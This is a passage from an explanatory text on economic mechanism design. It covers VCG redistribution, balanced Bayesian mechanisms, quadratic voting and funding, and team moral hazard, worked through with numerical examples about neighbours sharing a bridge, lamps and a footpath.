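(5/6) max(x + y, C) + (2/3) max(x + y, C/2) − (1/3) max(x, C/2) − C/3.

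Applied to the neighbours, the formula gives the surpluses in the last column.

| Values of Ana, Ben and Cal | First-best S | Pivot surplus | Surplus under the 2/3 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70, 25, 20 | 115 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 90, 0, 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 90, 90, 90 | 270 | 0 | 90 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 0 | 30 |

At the neighbours' actual values the rule does very well. Ana still pays 15, but Ben receives 8.33 and Cal 5.83. The rule does worse in the last two rows, where the neighbours agree completely and still waste a third of the first-best. Someone who thinks such agreement is common and a lone enthusiast is rare could reasonably prefer the pivot mechanism.

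### From four people to twenty

The same method gives an upper bound for any number of people, using only cases in which everyone reports either zero or one fixed amount. The loss under this bound falls to about a thousandth for a million people. Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured that mechanisms could reach the bound for every group size, but for more than three people they had only a heuristic. It estimates the surplus by assuming that a person's missing report resembles one of the others', pays rebates based on that estimate, and charges everyone enough to cover the largest possible deficit. For six people it guarantees 0.394.

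In 2016 Mingyu Guo found a mechanism whose guarantee stays at 0.102 however large the group becomes. *An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem* (Guo, 2019) raised the guarantee to (n + 1)/(2n) for n people, which is 0.55 for ten people and always above one half. For every possible group of three people, the newer mechanism treats the total of everyone else's reports as known and applies an extended form of an optimal three-person rule. It then averages the resulting fees over all the groups.

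If the total value is at least four times the cost, this mechanism loses nothing. Guo calculated that with 50 people whose values are spread evenly between zero and the whole cost, this happens at least 99.1% of the time. But such a project would typically be worth 25 times its cost, so the group would hardly need a mechanism to decide on it. The decision is difficult when the total value is near the cost.

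Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, searches for the fee formula by training a small neural network to compute the fee from the others' reports. After each stretch of training, an exact optimisation program finds the values at which the current formula performs worst, and these are added to the training examples.

The exact search matters because random testing misses the bad cases. One of the mechanisms for ten people guarantees 0.685, but its worst result in 10,000 random cases was 0.765. Naroditskiy and colleagues had already found the same problem with the pivot mechanism, which guarantees only 0.1 for ten people but never fell below 0.827 in a million random cases.

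| People | Pivot mechanism | Formula of 2019 | Neural networks | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.715 | 0.868 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.690 | 0.882 |

For four and five people, the networks come within 0.0001 of the bound, which settles the conjecture for those sizes apart from rounding. The four-person formula needs only five hidden units. From six people on, a gap remains, and nobody knows whether better mechanisms or a tighter bound would close it. The method becomes impractical at about twenty people because each exact search takes too long.

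### Guo's proof for large groups

Guo's 2019 paper also contains a mechanism whose ratio tends to 1 as the group grows, but only if every value is a fraction of the cost with a limited denominator. With denominators of at most 10, it guarantees a ratio of 0.553 for 10,000 people and 0.995 for a million. But then anyone who values the project must value it at a tenth of its cost or more, which is implausible for a bridge serving a million people. If each of n people values the project at 1/n of its cost, the mechanism burns almost three times the first-best.

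Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, removed the condition and proved that the ratio can tend to 1 for any values. Let s be the total of the reported values, and let the shortfall g be the amount by which s falls below the cost, or zero if it does not. Then S = s + g. If each person's fee were the total of the others' reported values plus (n − 1)/n of the shortfall, the fees would add up to (n − 1)S and the budget would balance. But the shortfall depends on the person's own report, which the fee may not use, so the mechanism has to estimate the shortfall from the others' reports.

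The first estimate replaces the missing report with one drawn at random from the others and averages over the draws. For the neighbours the true shortfall is 0, since 115 exceeds 90. For Ana's fee, the mechanism adds 25 or 20 to the others' total of 45, so the average shortfall is 22.5. For Ben's and Cal's fees the estimate is 0, because the other two values already reach 90. The average of the three estimates is 7.5, and the fees collect 15 too much, which is twice that average.

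The error in this estimate depends on the total in a known way, and only the total is unknown. The mechanism can therefore fill in the missing report again to estimate the error, then add the result to the first estimate. For the neighbours, this lowers the average estimate from 7.5 to 5.625 and the excess from 15 to 11.25. A third round estimates the error that remains after the second, and so on.

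To bound what is left after m rounds, Guo writes the shortfall as a combination of cosine waves. Each round multiplies every wave by a factor between 0 and 1, and an inequality from complex analysis limits how much weight the slowly shrinking waves can carry. The remaining error is at most 1/H_m times the average report, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This calculation lets people draw from all the reports, their own included. Drawing only from the others' reports, as honesty requires, adds at most 4m2^m/n times the average report. Together the two limits give

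b = 1/H_m + 4m2^m/n.

The error can be positive or negative, so the fees could still collect too little. Guo therefore adds a charge of b/n times the others' total to each person's fee, and these charges add up to exactly the largest possible deficit. In the worst case, the error and the charges both take money from the group. The group then loses at most 2bS, so the ratio is at least 1 − 2b.

Adding rounds shrinks the first term of b but rapidly increases the second, so using many rounds works only for very large groups. For the guarantee to exceed one half, b must be below 1/4, which requires H_m to exceed 4. H_30 is 3.995 and H_31 is 4.027, so the mechanism needs at least 31 rounds. With 31 rounds, the second term must be below 0.0017, which takes about 157 trillion people. With 32 rounds, the best choice, it takes about 153 trillion, more than 18,000 times the number of people alive.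 Guo's rule for choosing m, which is simpler and designed only for the limit, would need 2^62 people, or about 4.6 quintillion. Even a guarantee above zero requires about 10,300 people.

The 2019 formula guarantees more than one half for a group of any size, so it remains the better guarantee for every group that could exist. The new proof settles the question of principle by showing that honesty and efficiency become, in the words of Guo's 2019 paper, "free constraints" in the limit, since even a group that dropped them could not do better in the worst case. The new mechanism may perform better than its guarantee, because Guo bounds the corrections crudely and does not know whether the bounds are tight. Guo credits the AI model GPT-6 Astra with finding the repeated correction and a first proof, which Guo then rewrote and checked.

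The number of steps needed to compute the fees exactly grows faster than any power of n. Random sampling makes the computation practical and keeps honesty a dominant strategy, but the mechanism is then guaranteed to avoid a deficit only on average.

The public-project ratios above are for mechanisms that people cannot opt out of. In the last row of the earlier table, each neighbour values the bridge at the 30 it costs them, and under the 2/3 rule each ends up 10 worse off than with no mechanism. Cavallo's results imply that if people could refuse such outcomes, the neighbours could receive no rebates, and the plain pivot mechanism would be the best they could do.

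## The case for relying on what people believe about one another

When the neighbours shared Ana's tax equally, Ben gained by lying because his report changed the size of his own rebate. Cavallo and Guo prevent this by computing each person's rebate without using that person's report, but some money is then usually left over. In papers of 1975 and 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to leave nothing over, and Kenneth Arrow independently reached the same mechanism in 1979. Their mechanism requires only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given that person's beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others are honest, rather than the best choice whatever the others report. Economists call this Bayesian incentive compatibility.

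### The expected-externality transfer

Groves transfers contain the others' actual reported net values, which is why they generally cannot balance. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet pay each person the others' expected net value instead. Write d for the efficient decision, θ_j for j's true type and θ_−i for the types of everyone except i. If i reports r_i, the expected effect of that report on the others is

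e_i(r_i) = E[ sum of v_j(d(r_i, θ_−i), θ_j) over everyone except i ],

where E averages over the others' possible types. Person i receives this amount and pays an equal part of everyone else's:

t_i = e_i(r_i) − [sum of e_j(r_j) over everyone except i] / (n − 1).

The transfers sum to zero because each e_j is added once, in j's own transfer, and e_j/(n − 1) is subtracted in each of the other n − 1 transfers. This holds for any reports, honest or not.

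To see why honesty is best on average, note that i's report has no influence on the part i pays towards the others' sums. Apart from that constant, i's average utility is

E[ v_i(d(r_i, θ_−i), θ_i) + sum of v_j(d(r_i, θ_−i), θ_j) over everyone except i ].

For each list of the others' types, the bracket equals the group's true total net value under the decision that i's report leads to. An honest report leads to the decision with the largest total for every such list, so it also gives the largest average.

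Suppose two people are deciding whether to build a project. Each has a net value of 3 or −1, with equal chance and independently of the other, and they build unless both report −1. If one person reports 3, the project is built, so the other gets 3 or −1 with equal chance, an average of 1. If one person reports −1, the project is built only when the other's value is 3, so the other gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. Each person receives the average that their own report gives the other, minus the average that the other's report gives them. A person with 3 who meets a person with −1 therefore receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, meaning they pay the other 0.5. When the two values are the same, no money moves.

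| True value | Report | Utility if the other has 3 | Utility if the other has −1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 3 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.25 |

These are all the possible lies, and each lowers the liar's payoff by 1 on average. Honesty is still not a dominant strategy, because someone with a value of 3 who knew the other person also had 3 would claim −1 and get 3.5 instead of 3. A person with a value of −1 can also expect to lose by taking part, which matters if people are free to stay out.

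Like the earlier pair whose only values were −1 and 2, these two could manage without transfers. A pair choosing an amount could not. Suppose that Ana and Cal alone choose the number of lamps for their lane, and that K lamps cost K², split equally. The quadratic exception does not cover groups of two. If both values per lamp come independently from one distribution with average μ, the expected-externality transfer to Ana is

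(θ_C − θ_A)(θ_A + θ_C − 2μ)/8.

With values of 9 and 3 and an average of 5, they put up 6 lamps and Ana pays Cal 1.5. The decision is efficient, and their transfers sum to zero.

### From balance on average to balance in every case

A budget is easy to balance on average. In the two-person project, the pivot mechanism charges a person who values the project at 3 a tax of 1 for overriding a person who values it at −1. This happens half the time, so the average surplus is 0.5. The mechanism can pay each person a fixed 0.25 without affecting anyone's incentives. The transfers then sum to zero on average, but the pair needs 0.5 from outside whenever their values agree and has 0.5 left over whenever they differ.

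*A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints* (Börgers and Norman 2005, published in *Economic Theory* in 2009) gives a simple proof of the equivalence behind the matching-market result mentioned earlier. When types are independent, requiring transfers to balance exactly is no more restrictive than requiring them to balance on average, even if people may stay out once they know their own type.

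The conversion takes one step. Let T_i(θ_i) be the transfer that person i can expect, on average over the others' types, and let m_i be the average of T_i over i's own types. The new transfer is

T_i(θ_i) − [sum of T_j(θ_j) − m_j over everyone except i] / (n − 1).

The subtracted terms average zero whatever i reports, so i's expected transfer and incentive to be honest stay the same. The new transfers add up to the sum of the m_i, which is zero if the old transfers balanced on average. In the example, a person with 3 expects a transfer of −0.25 (half of the tax of 1, less the fixed 0.25), and a person with −1 expects +0.25. When they meet, the new transfer to the person with 3 is −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5, the same as before.

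Börgers and Norman interpret their result as one about efficient risk allocation. When the budget balances only on average, an outsider absorbs any surplus or deficit, whereas exact balance shifts that risk to the members. Members with quasi-linear utility are indifferent to this risk, but risk-averse members would not be, so the equivalence between the two kinds of balance depends on quasi-linear utility.

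d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, their conference paper of 1975 about firms that share a public input, balanced the budget in a way that bears directly on Ben's lie. Every firm takes an equal part of the actual imbalance. Since a firm could then influence its part through its report, the mechanism cancels the amount that the firm can expect from the report it sends, and settles that amount with another firm. What a firm expects to get from the sharing therefore does not depend on its own report. In the two-person project the pivot surplus averages 0.5 whichever value a person reports, so these corrections cancel out, and splitting the tax equally is already enough.

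### When one person's value is a clue to another's

The proof that people report honestly relies on independence because the mechanism computes the others' expected net value from the reporting person's beliefs, and under independence those beliefs do not depend on that person's type. Lying can be better when values are correlated. Suppose each of the two people thinks it 90% likely that the other has the same value. With the transfer of 0.5, a person whose value is 3 then gets 2.95 on average by being honest and 3.15 by claiming −1.

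Recomputing the expected effects with the 90% figure does not help. The transfer reverses direction, so the person with −1 now pays 2.3 to the person with 3. Someone with −1 then gets −0.33 on average by being honest and 1.07 by claiming 3.

d’Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, found the exact condition on beliefs under which a group can always repair this. They call it condition C. Pick any amount to collect from the group, varying in any way with everyone's types. Condition C requires that some set of transfers collects exactly that amount in every case and gives nobody a reason to lie. If it holds, balance is a matter of addition. Take Groves transfers, find transfers that collect exactly what the Groves transfers pay out in total, and add the two sets. Neither set rewards a lie, so the sum does not either. d'Aspremont and colleagues also prove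 the converse. If every mechanism that is honest on average has a balanced version, condition C must hold.

A mechanism can balance its budget without giving anyone a new reason to lie if one person has the right kind of beliefs about the others. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1982), in *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs*, say that a person has "free beliefs" if those beliefs do not depend on the person's own type. Suppose Cal has free beliefs. Cal receives whatever surplus the mechanism produces and pays Ana and Ben, in equal parts, the expected surplus given Cal's report. Cal's receipts and payments cancel on average whatever Cal reports, so Cal has no new reason to lie. Ana and Ben have no new reason to lie either, because the money they get depends only on Cal's report.

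If nobody has free beliefs, the group can use the correlation by setting up bets. Suppose Ana thinks Ben's value is 80% likely to be high when her own is high, and 20% likely when her own is low. Cal pays Ana 10 if her report matches Ben's, and Ana pays Cal 10 if it does not. On average, Ana gains 6 if she is honest and loses 6 if she lies. She can then take over the group's surplus, even if this would otherwise let her gain up to 12 by lying. A fixed payment of 6 from Ana to Cal makes the bet fair. Ben has no money at stake, and Cal's report does not affect the bet.

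A bet of this sort needs a third person, because otherwise the person betting against Ana would also make the report that settles the bet. For two people, condition C amounts to independence. For three or more people with finitely many types, it holds for nearly all probability distributions, in the sense that the exceptions form a closed set with no interior. This result does not limit the size of the bets. If Ana's two beliefs were 51% and 49%, the stake needed to deter the same lie would be 300 instead of 10, which few neighbours would accept.

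Condition C guarantees balance for every project and every set of values, so a group may still balance its transfers in a particular case where the condition fails. But d'Aspremont and colleagues report that for some beliefs and values, no efficient and balanced mechanism makes honesty best even on average.

### Buying votes at a quadratic price

The expected-externality formula is hard to apply. In *Electoral Design* (2012), Goeree and Zhang propose a simpler balanced scheme for a group choosing between two proposals, neither favoured in advance. A voter gains |v| if the preferred proposal wins and loses |v| if the other one does. Voters can buy votes for either proposal, and b votes cost an amount proportional to b². The proposal with more votes wins, and each voter receives the average of what the others paid. Each payment is thus split equally among the other voters, so the budget balances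 whatever people bid.

For 2n + 1 voters whose values have a standard deviation of σ, the price of b votes is

b² / (2√(nπ) σ).

In a large electorate, each vote raises the chance of winning by a small and roughly constant amount, so an extra vote is worth an amount proportional to the voter's value, v. The cost of an extra vote rises in proportion to b, the number of votes bought. At this price, the worth and cost of an extra vote are equal when a voter buys v votes. Each side's vote total then equals the sum of its supporters' values, so the proposal with the higher total value wins. With eleven voters whose values have a standard deviation of 1, someone with a value of 2 pays about 0.50, and someone with a value of 0.5 pays about 0.03.

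Like the expected-externality transfer, the scheme combines a term based on a voter's own message with an average of such terms from everyone else. The amounts also match. A voter with value v changes the result only if the others lean the other way by less than v, which has a probability of about v / (2√(nπ) σ). The others then lose twice their margin, or v on average. Their expected loss is therefore about v² / (2√(nπ) σ), which is the price of v votes.

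The outcome is efficient in the limit of a large electorate. Goeree and Zhang also solve the game exactly for two voters whose values follow the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A voter with value v buys √(2(1 − exp(−v²/2))) votes. This number rises with the strength of the preference, so the voter who cares more always wins and the result is fully efficient, although nobody bids their true value. For electorates in between, they rely on numerical solutions, in which the efficiency losses are slight.

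Majority voting does worse when neither proposal is favoured in advance. With normally distributed values and a large electorate, it achieves about 80% of the first-best. Goeree and Zhang calculate that in a large electorate a voter's expected gain from replacing voting with bidding is proportional to (|v| − σ)², where v is the voter's value and σ is the standard deviation of values. Almost every type of voter is therefore better off. Those who care little gain because they receive rebates from those who care a lot.

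### What the designer has to know

The price of votes depends on σ, so whoever sets it must know how spread out the values are. The other mechanisms in this section require more knowledge. In their 1975 paper, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume that the central agency knows every firm's beliefs about the other firms, and in 1979 they describe independence as very restrictive because it makes everyone's beliefs common knowledge. They suggest that the members might use preliminary evidence to agree on a class of beliefs and have the agency reject any announcement outside it.

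When a mechanism assumes the wrong beliefs, people can gain by misreporting their values. Suppose the mechanism for Ana and Cal's lamps assumes that values average 5, but Ana thinks Cal's value averages 7. She does best to report a value of 8 instead of her true 9, an understatement of half the gap between the two averages. The transfers still sum to zero, but the pair puts up too few lamps.

Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, calls it highly implausible that a designer has this information, and studies how far the balanced mechanism can work without it. Hellwig considers groups whose members' values all depend on a common shock, such as a recession, and are independent given that shock. Without such a shock, the average value in a large group would be nearly certain in advance, so there would be little need to ask members for their values.

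Hellwig states that efficiency and exact balance remain compatible under a common shock, and proposes working out balanced transfers for each state of the shock and averaging them. The averaged transfers sum to zero, but the proof that they keep people honest does not account for the fact that a person's own value is evidence about the shock. In the two-person project, suppose that each person has a value of 3 with a probability of about 95% in good times and about 5% in bad times, and that both states are equally likely. Each person then thinks it about 90% likely that the other has the same value. Averaging gives the transfer of 0.5, and a person whose value is 3 gains by claiming −1. For three or more people with finitely many possible values, efficiency and exact balance are still compatible as long as each value leads to different beliefs about the others, because the group can then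 use bets like Ana's.

Hellwig's other main result does not depend on this construction. It concerns mechanisms in which honesty is best on average whatever distribution the members' values are independently drawn from, so nobody has to know the distribution. Hellwig does not know whether this requirement is weaker than dominance, but shows that no mechanism for three or more people that treats everyone alike can meet it while deciding efficiently and balancing the budget exactly.

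The bridge, which costs 90, shows why. Each neighbour values it at 0, 15 or 82.5 before any cost share, and each payment is a neighbour's total bill, including their share of the cost.

1. Suppose each neighbour is nearly certain that the other two have 82.5. The group then builds whatever that neighbour reports, so the bill cannot depend on the report. If all three have 82.5, equal treatment makes each bill 30. Someone who reports 0 against two neighbours with 82.5 must therefore also pay 30.
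2. Suppose each is nearly certain that the other two have 0. No single value covers the cost, so there is no bridge and, by the same reasoning, no bill. Now let one of the other two have 82.5. Someone with 15 can get the bridge by being honest, or report 0 and pay nothing, so the bill for reporting 15 is at most 15. Someone with 82.5 could also report 15, and so pays at most 15 as well.
3. Let two neighbours have 82.5 and the third 0. The bridge is worth building, but the bills come to at most 15 + 15 + 30 = 60.

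The neighbours are 30 short, so no such mechanism exists. Hellwig instead proposes keeping the pivot mechanism, which does not rely on beliefs, and accepting its surplus. If the cost grows in proportion to the group, the probability that the mechanism collects any surplus tends to zero as the group grows, but this helps little with only three neighbours.

### A published menu of balanced payment rules

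Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, proposes a way to balance the budget without relying on people's beliefs about one another's values. Before anyone reports, the designer publishes several payment rules, each of which balances exactly, and a procedure for picking one that doesn't depend on the reports, such as using an outside event. People know which rules are possible but not how likely each one is, and Odahara assumes they judge the set by the rule that would cost them most.

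In Odahara's example, three bidders value an object at 9, 6 and 1. In the usual second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the first bidder pays 6, the others pay nothing, and the 6 leaves the group. The menu replaces this with two rules.

| Rule in force | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 3 pays | Money leaving the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price auction | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
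| A | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A always returns the surplus to bidders 2 and 3, and rule B always returns it to bidder 1. The designer fixes this assignment before anyone bids, so it does not depend on who wins. Whatever the bids, rule A is worst for bidder 1 and rule B is worst for bidders 2 and 3, and under the worst rule each bidder pays exactly what the original auction would charge. A bidder who considers only the worst case therefore faces the same choice between honesty and lying as in the original auction, where honesty is a dominant strategy.

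Odahara proves that two rules for redistributing the surplus are enough for any mechanism that never runs a deficit, including the pivot mechanism. For the bridge, rule A would split Ana's tax of 15 equally between Ben and Cal, and rule B would return it to Ana. Under either rule, the neighbours together keep the full gain of 25. But each neighbour considers the rule that is worse for them, so Ana still expects 25, Ben −5 and Cal −10, as if the 15 had left the group.

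This menu is safe only if people are completely pessimistic. If Ben doubles Ana's tax by reporting −20, he receives 15 instead of 7.5 under rule A. Under rule B he gets nothing whether he lies or not. So he gains on average by lying if he thinks rule A has any chance of being used. Odahara shows the same for a losing bidder who raises her bid. Someone who looks only at the worst case is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so the menu gives even a pessimist no reason to be honest here.

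A designer who knows how pessimistic people are can adjust the menu. If people put some weight on the worst rule and the rest on the best, a suitable menu exists as long as the weight on the worst exceeds 1/n. The differences between the rules grow without limit as the weight falls towards that threshold. Information about the rules' frequencies has a similar effect. If people know and agree on the exact probabilities, only a mechanism that already balances can have such a menu. If they know only that each of three rules has a probability of at least 27%, Odahara's menu for the three bidders includes a rule that charges the winner 14 for an object worth 9. Repeated use would let people learn the frequencies, so Odahara recommends the method mainly for one-off settlements.

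Odahara also limits the case for relying on beliefs to groups that cannot lose any money, for example because their charter forbids it. Where some loss is acceptable, Odahara considers Cavallo-style rebates more robust. For the same three bidders, these rebates would return 2.67 of the 6 without any assumption about pessimism.

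## Freely chosen contributions, zero-sum taxes and money from outside

Every mechanism so far asks people to report, or bid on, what a decision is worth to them. Many groups instead let each person choose how much to contribute. A government or club can still tax and subsidise the contributors, so the question of whether transfers must sum to zero comes up here too.

### Why moving money between givers changes nothing

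Ana and Ben have 60 each and share a garden. Each person's utility is what they spend on themselves multiplied by the total spent on the garden. Unlike with quasi-linear utility, income affects how much each person gives. Given what the other contributes, each does best when they spend as much on themselves as the two spend on the garden together. Each therefore gives 20 and keeps 40, and the garden gets 40. This is too little, because if each gave 30, both would have a utility of 1,800 instead of 1,600.

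Suppose a government now takes 10 from Ana and hands it to Ben. Ana cuts her gift to 10 and Ben raises his to 30. The garden still gets 40, and each still spends 40 on themselves.

Peter Warr proved this neutrality theorem in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) extended it in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*. The proof works for any number of people and depends on the transfers summing to zero. Suppose that everyone except person i changes their gift by exactly the transfer they receive. Their gifts change by −t_i in total, because the transfers sum to zero. Person i has t_i more income and the others give t_i less, so i can reach the same combinations of own spending and public good as before. With ordinary convex preferences, the old combination is still the best one, and i reaches it by giving t_i more. The same is true of everyone, so the new gifts are an equilibrium.

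The same reasoning applies if the government spends the money on the garden. If it takes 10 from each neighbour and adds 20 to the garden, each gives 10 less.

The theorem fails when a transfer changes who gives. If the government takes 30 from Ana, she has 30 left and would like to give a negative amount. She can't, so she gives nothing, Ben gives 45 out of his 90, and the garden gets more than before. The theorem also fails when givers are large enough to affect prices, as countries may be. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality depends on people ignoring the effect of their gifts on the relative price of private goods. Barbieri and Malueg found that when people do not know one another's values or costs, public spending can reduce private gifts by the same amount, by less, or by more.

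Within those limits, lump-sum transfers between givers cannot cure underprovision. To change what people give, a transfer has to depend on the gifts.

### Rewarding people who give more than the others

Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed a transfer of this kind. Person i gives g_i and receives

t_i = β (g_i − average gift of the others),

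which is a tax if i gives less than the others do. The transfers sum to zero whatever people give. Each gift g_i enters i's own transfer with weight β and the transfers of the other n − 1 people with weight −β/(n − 1) each, so the weights cancel.

With transfers at rate β, an extra unit costs the giver 1 − β. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal maintain a footpath, and each values total spending of G at 20√G, so one more unit is worth 10/√G to each. Without transfers, they stop giving when 10/√G = 1, at G = 100. The total is efficient when their three marginal values add up to 1, so 30/√G = 1 and G = 900. With β = 2/3, an extra unit costs the giver 1/3, so they stop when 10/√G = 1/3, which is also at G = 900. For n identical people, the efficient rate is 1 − 1/n, because each person then stops at a marginal value of 1/n and the n marginal values add up to 1.

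At that rate the formula simplifies to t_i = g_i − G/n, so everyone pays an equal share of the total, however the gifts are divided. If Ana puts in all 900, she gets 600 back and Ben and Cal pay 300 each. This prevents free-riding, but it also makes the scheme inefficient when people value the good differently. Suppose Ana values the footpath at 30√G, Ben at 20√G and Cal at 10√G. The efficient amount is still 900, but Ana pays only a third of any extra spending, so she keeps giving until the total reaches 2,025. Ben and Cal want less and give nothing, yet each pays 675, although the footpath is worth only 450 to Cal. A rate of one half would bring Ana down to 900, but somebody would have to know how much she values the footpath to choose that rate.

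Falkinger emphasises that the scheme works even if people know that their own taxes fund the subsidies. *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods*, which tested the scheme in the laboratory, adds that the budget balances whatever people contribute.

### Teams whose members cannot see who did what

Falkinger's scheme requires someone to see each person's gift. Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies groups in which only the joint result is visible.

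Suppose the three neighbours run a market stall. Each hour any of them works adds 12 to the takings, and working h hours costs that person h² in effort, measured in money. An extra hour costs about 2h, so the efficient amount is 6 hours each. The takings are then 216, and an equal share leaves each person with 72 − 36 = 36 after effort. But if they split the takings equally and nobody records hours, each person gets only 4 of the 12 that an extra hour brings in. Each stops at 2 hours, the takings fall to 72, and each is left with 24 − 4 = 20.

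Changing the split does not help. Let s_i(x) be person i's share when the takings are x. For i to work efficiently, s_i must rise by 1 when x rises by 1, so that i receives everything an extra hour of work brings in. If the shares always add up to x, their slopes add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, warns that this argument rules out only smooth sharing rules, and a group could choose a rule with jumps.

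A slightly longer argument also covers those rules. Suppose all three work 6 hours, except that one leaves five minutes early. The takings drop by 1, and that person saves 0.99 in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut that person's share by at least 0.99. The shares depend only on the takings, which would be the same whoever had left, so the rule must cut all three shares by that much. The shares then fall by at least 2.97 in total while the takings fall by 1, which is impossible if the shares always add up to the takings.

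Efficient effort becomes an equilibrium if an outsider can keep any takings not paid to the neighbours. For instance, each neighbour gets 72 if the takings reach 216, and otherwise the outsider takes everything. Nobody then gains by leaving early, and the outsider receives nothing as long as everyone works. But everyone staying at home is also an equilibrium, because a neighbour working alone would need 18 hours to reach 216, and no one would do that for 72.

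*Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of notes on his work, gives a rule without this second equilibrium. For the stall, it pays each person the whole takings minus 144 whenever the takings are below 216. Each person now bears the full loss in takings from leaving early, so 6 hours is best even if the others work less. These are Groves transfers in another setting, since each person's pay is the group's total less a fixed sum. The payments balance only when the takings are exactly 216. At 215, each person gets 71 and the outsider keeps 2.

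The threat is hard to carry out because, after a shortfall, the members would all rather split the money than hand it over. According to the notes, the arrangement does not survive renegotiation. An owner with a legal claim to the takings solves this problem, and economists have used Holmstrom's result to explain why firms have owners who do not share in the work.

But an owner who gains from failure may try to cause it, as Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal objected in 1984. If the owner secretly pays Ben to stay at home under the second rule, the takings fall to 144, each neighbour's pay falls from 72 to 0, and the owner keeps all 144. Ben loses only 36 because he also saves his effort, so any bribe between 36 and 144 leaves him and the owner better off at the expense of Ana and Cal. Two stalls could hold each other's forfeits instead, much as two villages can swap their pivot taxes, but each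 stall would then profit from the other's bad days.

Rasmusen (1987) studied teams whose members dislike risk. In such teams, a lottery can replace the outsider. After a shortfall, the group picks one member at random to bear a large loss and divides the money among the rest. The payments still sum to the takings, but the risk of being picked deters members more than a certain loss of the same average size would.

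The simplest solution is to observe how much each person works, which is how Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained the role of a boss in 1972. If the neighbours record their hours, they can split the takings equally and pay a bonus of 8 for each hour a person works above the others' average. An extra hour then earns 4 + 8 = 12, so 6 hours is best for each person whatever the others do, and the bonuses and penalties sum to zero. This is Falkinger's scheme with hours in place of gifts. It avoids Holmstrom's problem because the money a shirker loses goes to the others, whereas a rule based only on the total has to punish everyone at once. It also avoids the earlier impossibility, even if effort costs are privately known, because the right number of hours for Ana does not depend on Ben's effort cost.

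*How to share it out* (2017) constructs a rule that always pays out a team's whole profit and still leads every member to work efficiently, even when their efforts are not fully observed. The rule uses only some statistic of those efforts.

### Quadratic funding

An outsider can also put money in. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, objected that Falkinger's scheme needs a complete list of the people to tax and suits goods that matter only to a small community badly. They proposed quadratic funding, in which anyone may give to any project and a sponsor tops up the gifts. If the gifts to a project are c_1, …, c_n, the project receives

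F = (√c_1 + … + √c_n)².

Three gifts of 1 yield 9, of which 6 come from the sponsor's matching pool. Multiplying out the square gives a match of 2√(c_i c_j) for each pair of givers i and j, so the three pairs here add 2 each. A hundred gifts of 1 would yield 10,000, with 9,900 from the pool.

If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions c_i, the project gets about S/√c_i more when person i gives one more unit. Someone who values an extra unit of funding at v_i therefore gives until v_i = √c_i/S. These fractions add up to 1 across all givers, so the marginal values do too, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount.

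The rule also works when the neighbours value the footpath differently. If it is worth 30√F to Ana, 20√F to Ben and 10√F to Cal, they give 225, 100 and 25. The square roots of these contributions are 15, 10 and 5, which sum to 30, so the footpath gets 30² = 900. An extra unit of funding costs Ana 1/2, Ben 1/3 and Cal 1/6. These are their Lindahl prices, and nobody had to know their values to set them. Under Lindahl pricing, however, they would pay these prices on all 900 units, for totals of 450, 300 and 150. Here they give only 350 between them, and the pool supplies the other 550.

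The neighbours' transfers sum to +550. The total is zero only if the sponsor counts as a member with a transfer of −550 and no say in the decision.

### When the givers also fill the pool

The efficiency proof assumes that givers ignore where the match comes from. Buterin and colleagues also analyzed the case where givers fund the match through a tax and know it. Each gift then raises the giver's own tax bill, so everyone gives less. In a large population that shares the tax equally, people stop giving when the sum of their marginal values is about 2 instead of 1, so one more unit would still be worth about twice its cost.

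For n people with equal shares of the tax, the marginal values sum to 2 − 1/n. If three neighbours each value the footpath at 20√F, the sum is 5/3, and the footpath gets 324 instead of the efficient 900. Each neighbour gives 36 and pays 72 in tax.

| How the neighbours pay | Equal values: spending | Equal values: total gain | Unequal values: spending | Unequal values: total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
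| Gifts alone | 100 | 500 | 225 | 675 |
| Falkinger's scheme, β = 2/3 | 900 | 900 | 2,025 | 675 |
| Quadratic funding, sponsor pays the match | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Quadratic funding, neighbours taxed equally for the match | 324 | 756 | 352 | 773 |

The total gain is net of the sponsor's money. With unequal values, Falkinger's scheme overshoots by so much that the neighbours gain no more than they would from gifts alone. Quadratic funding does better, even when the neighbours pay for the match themselves.

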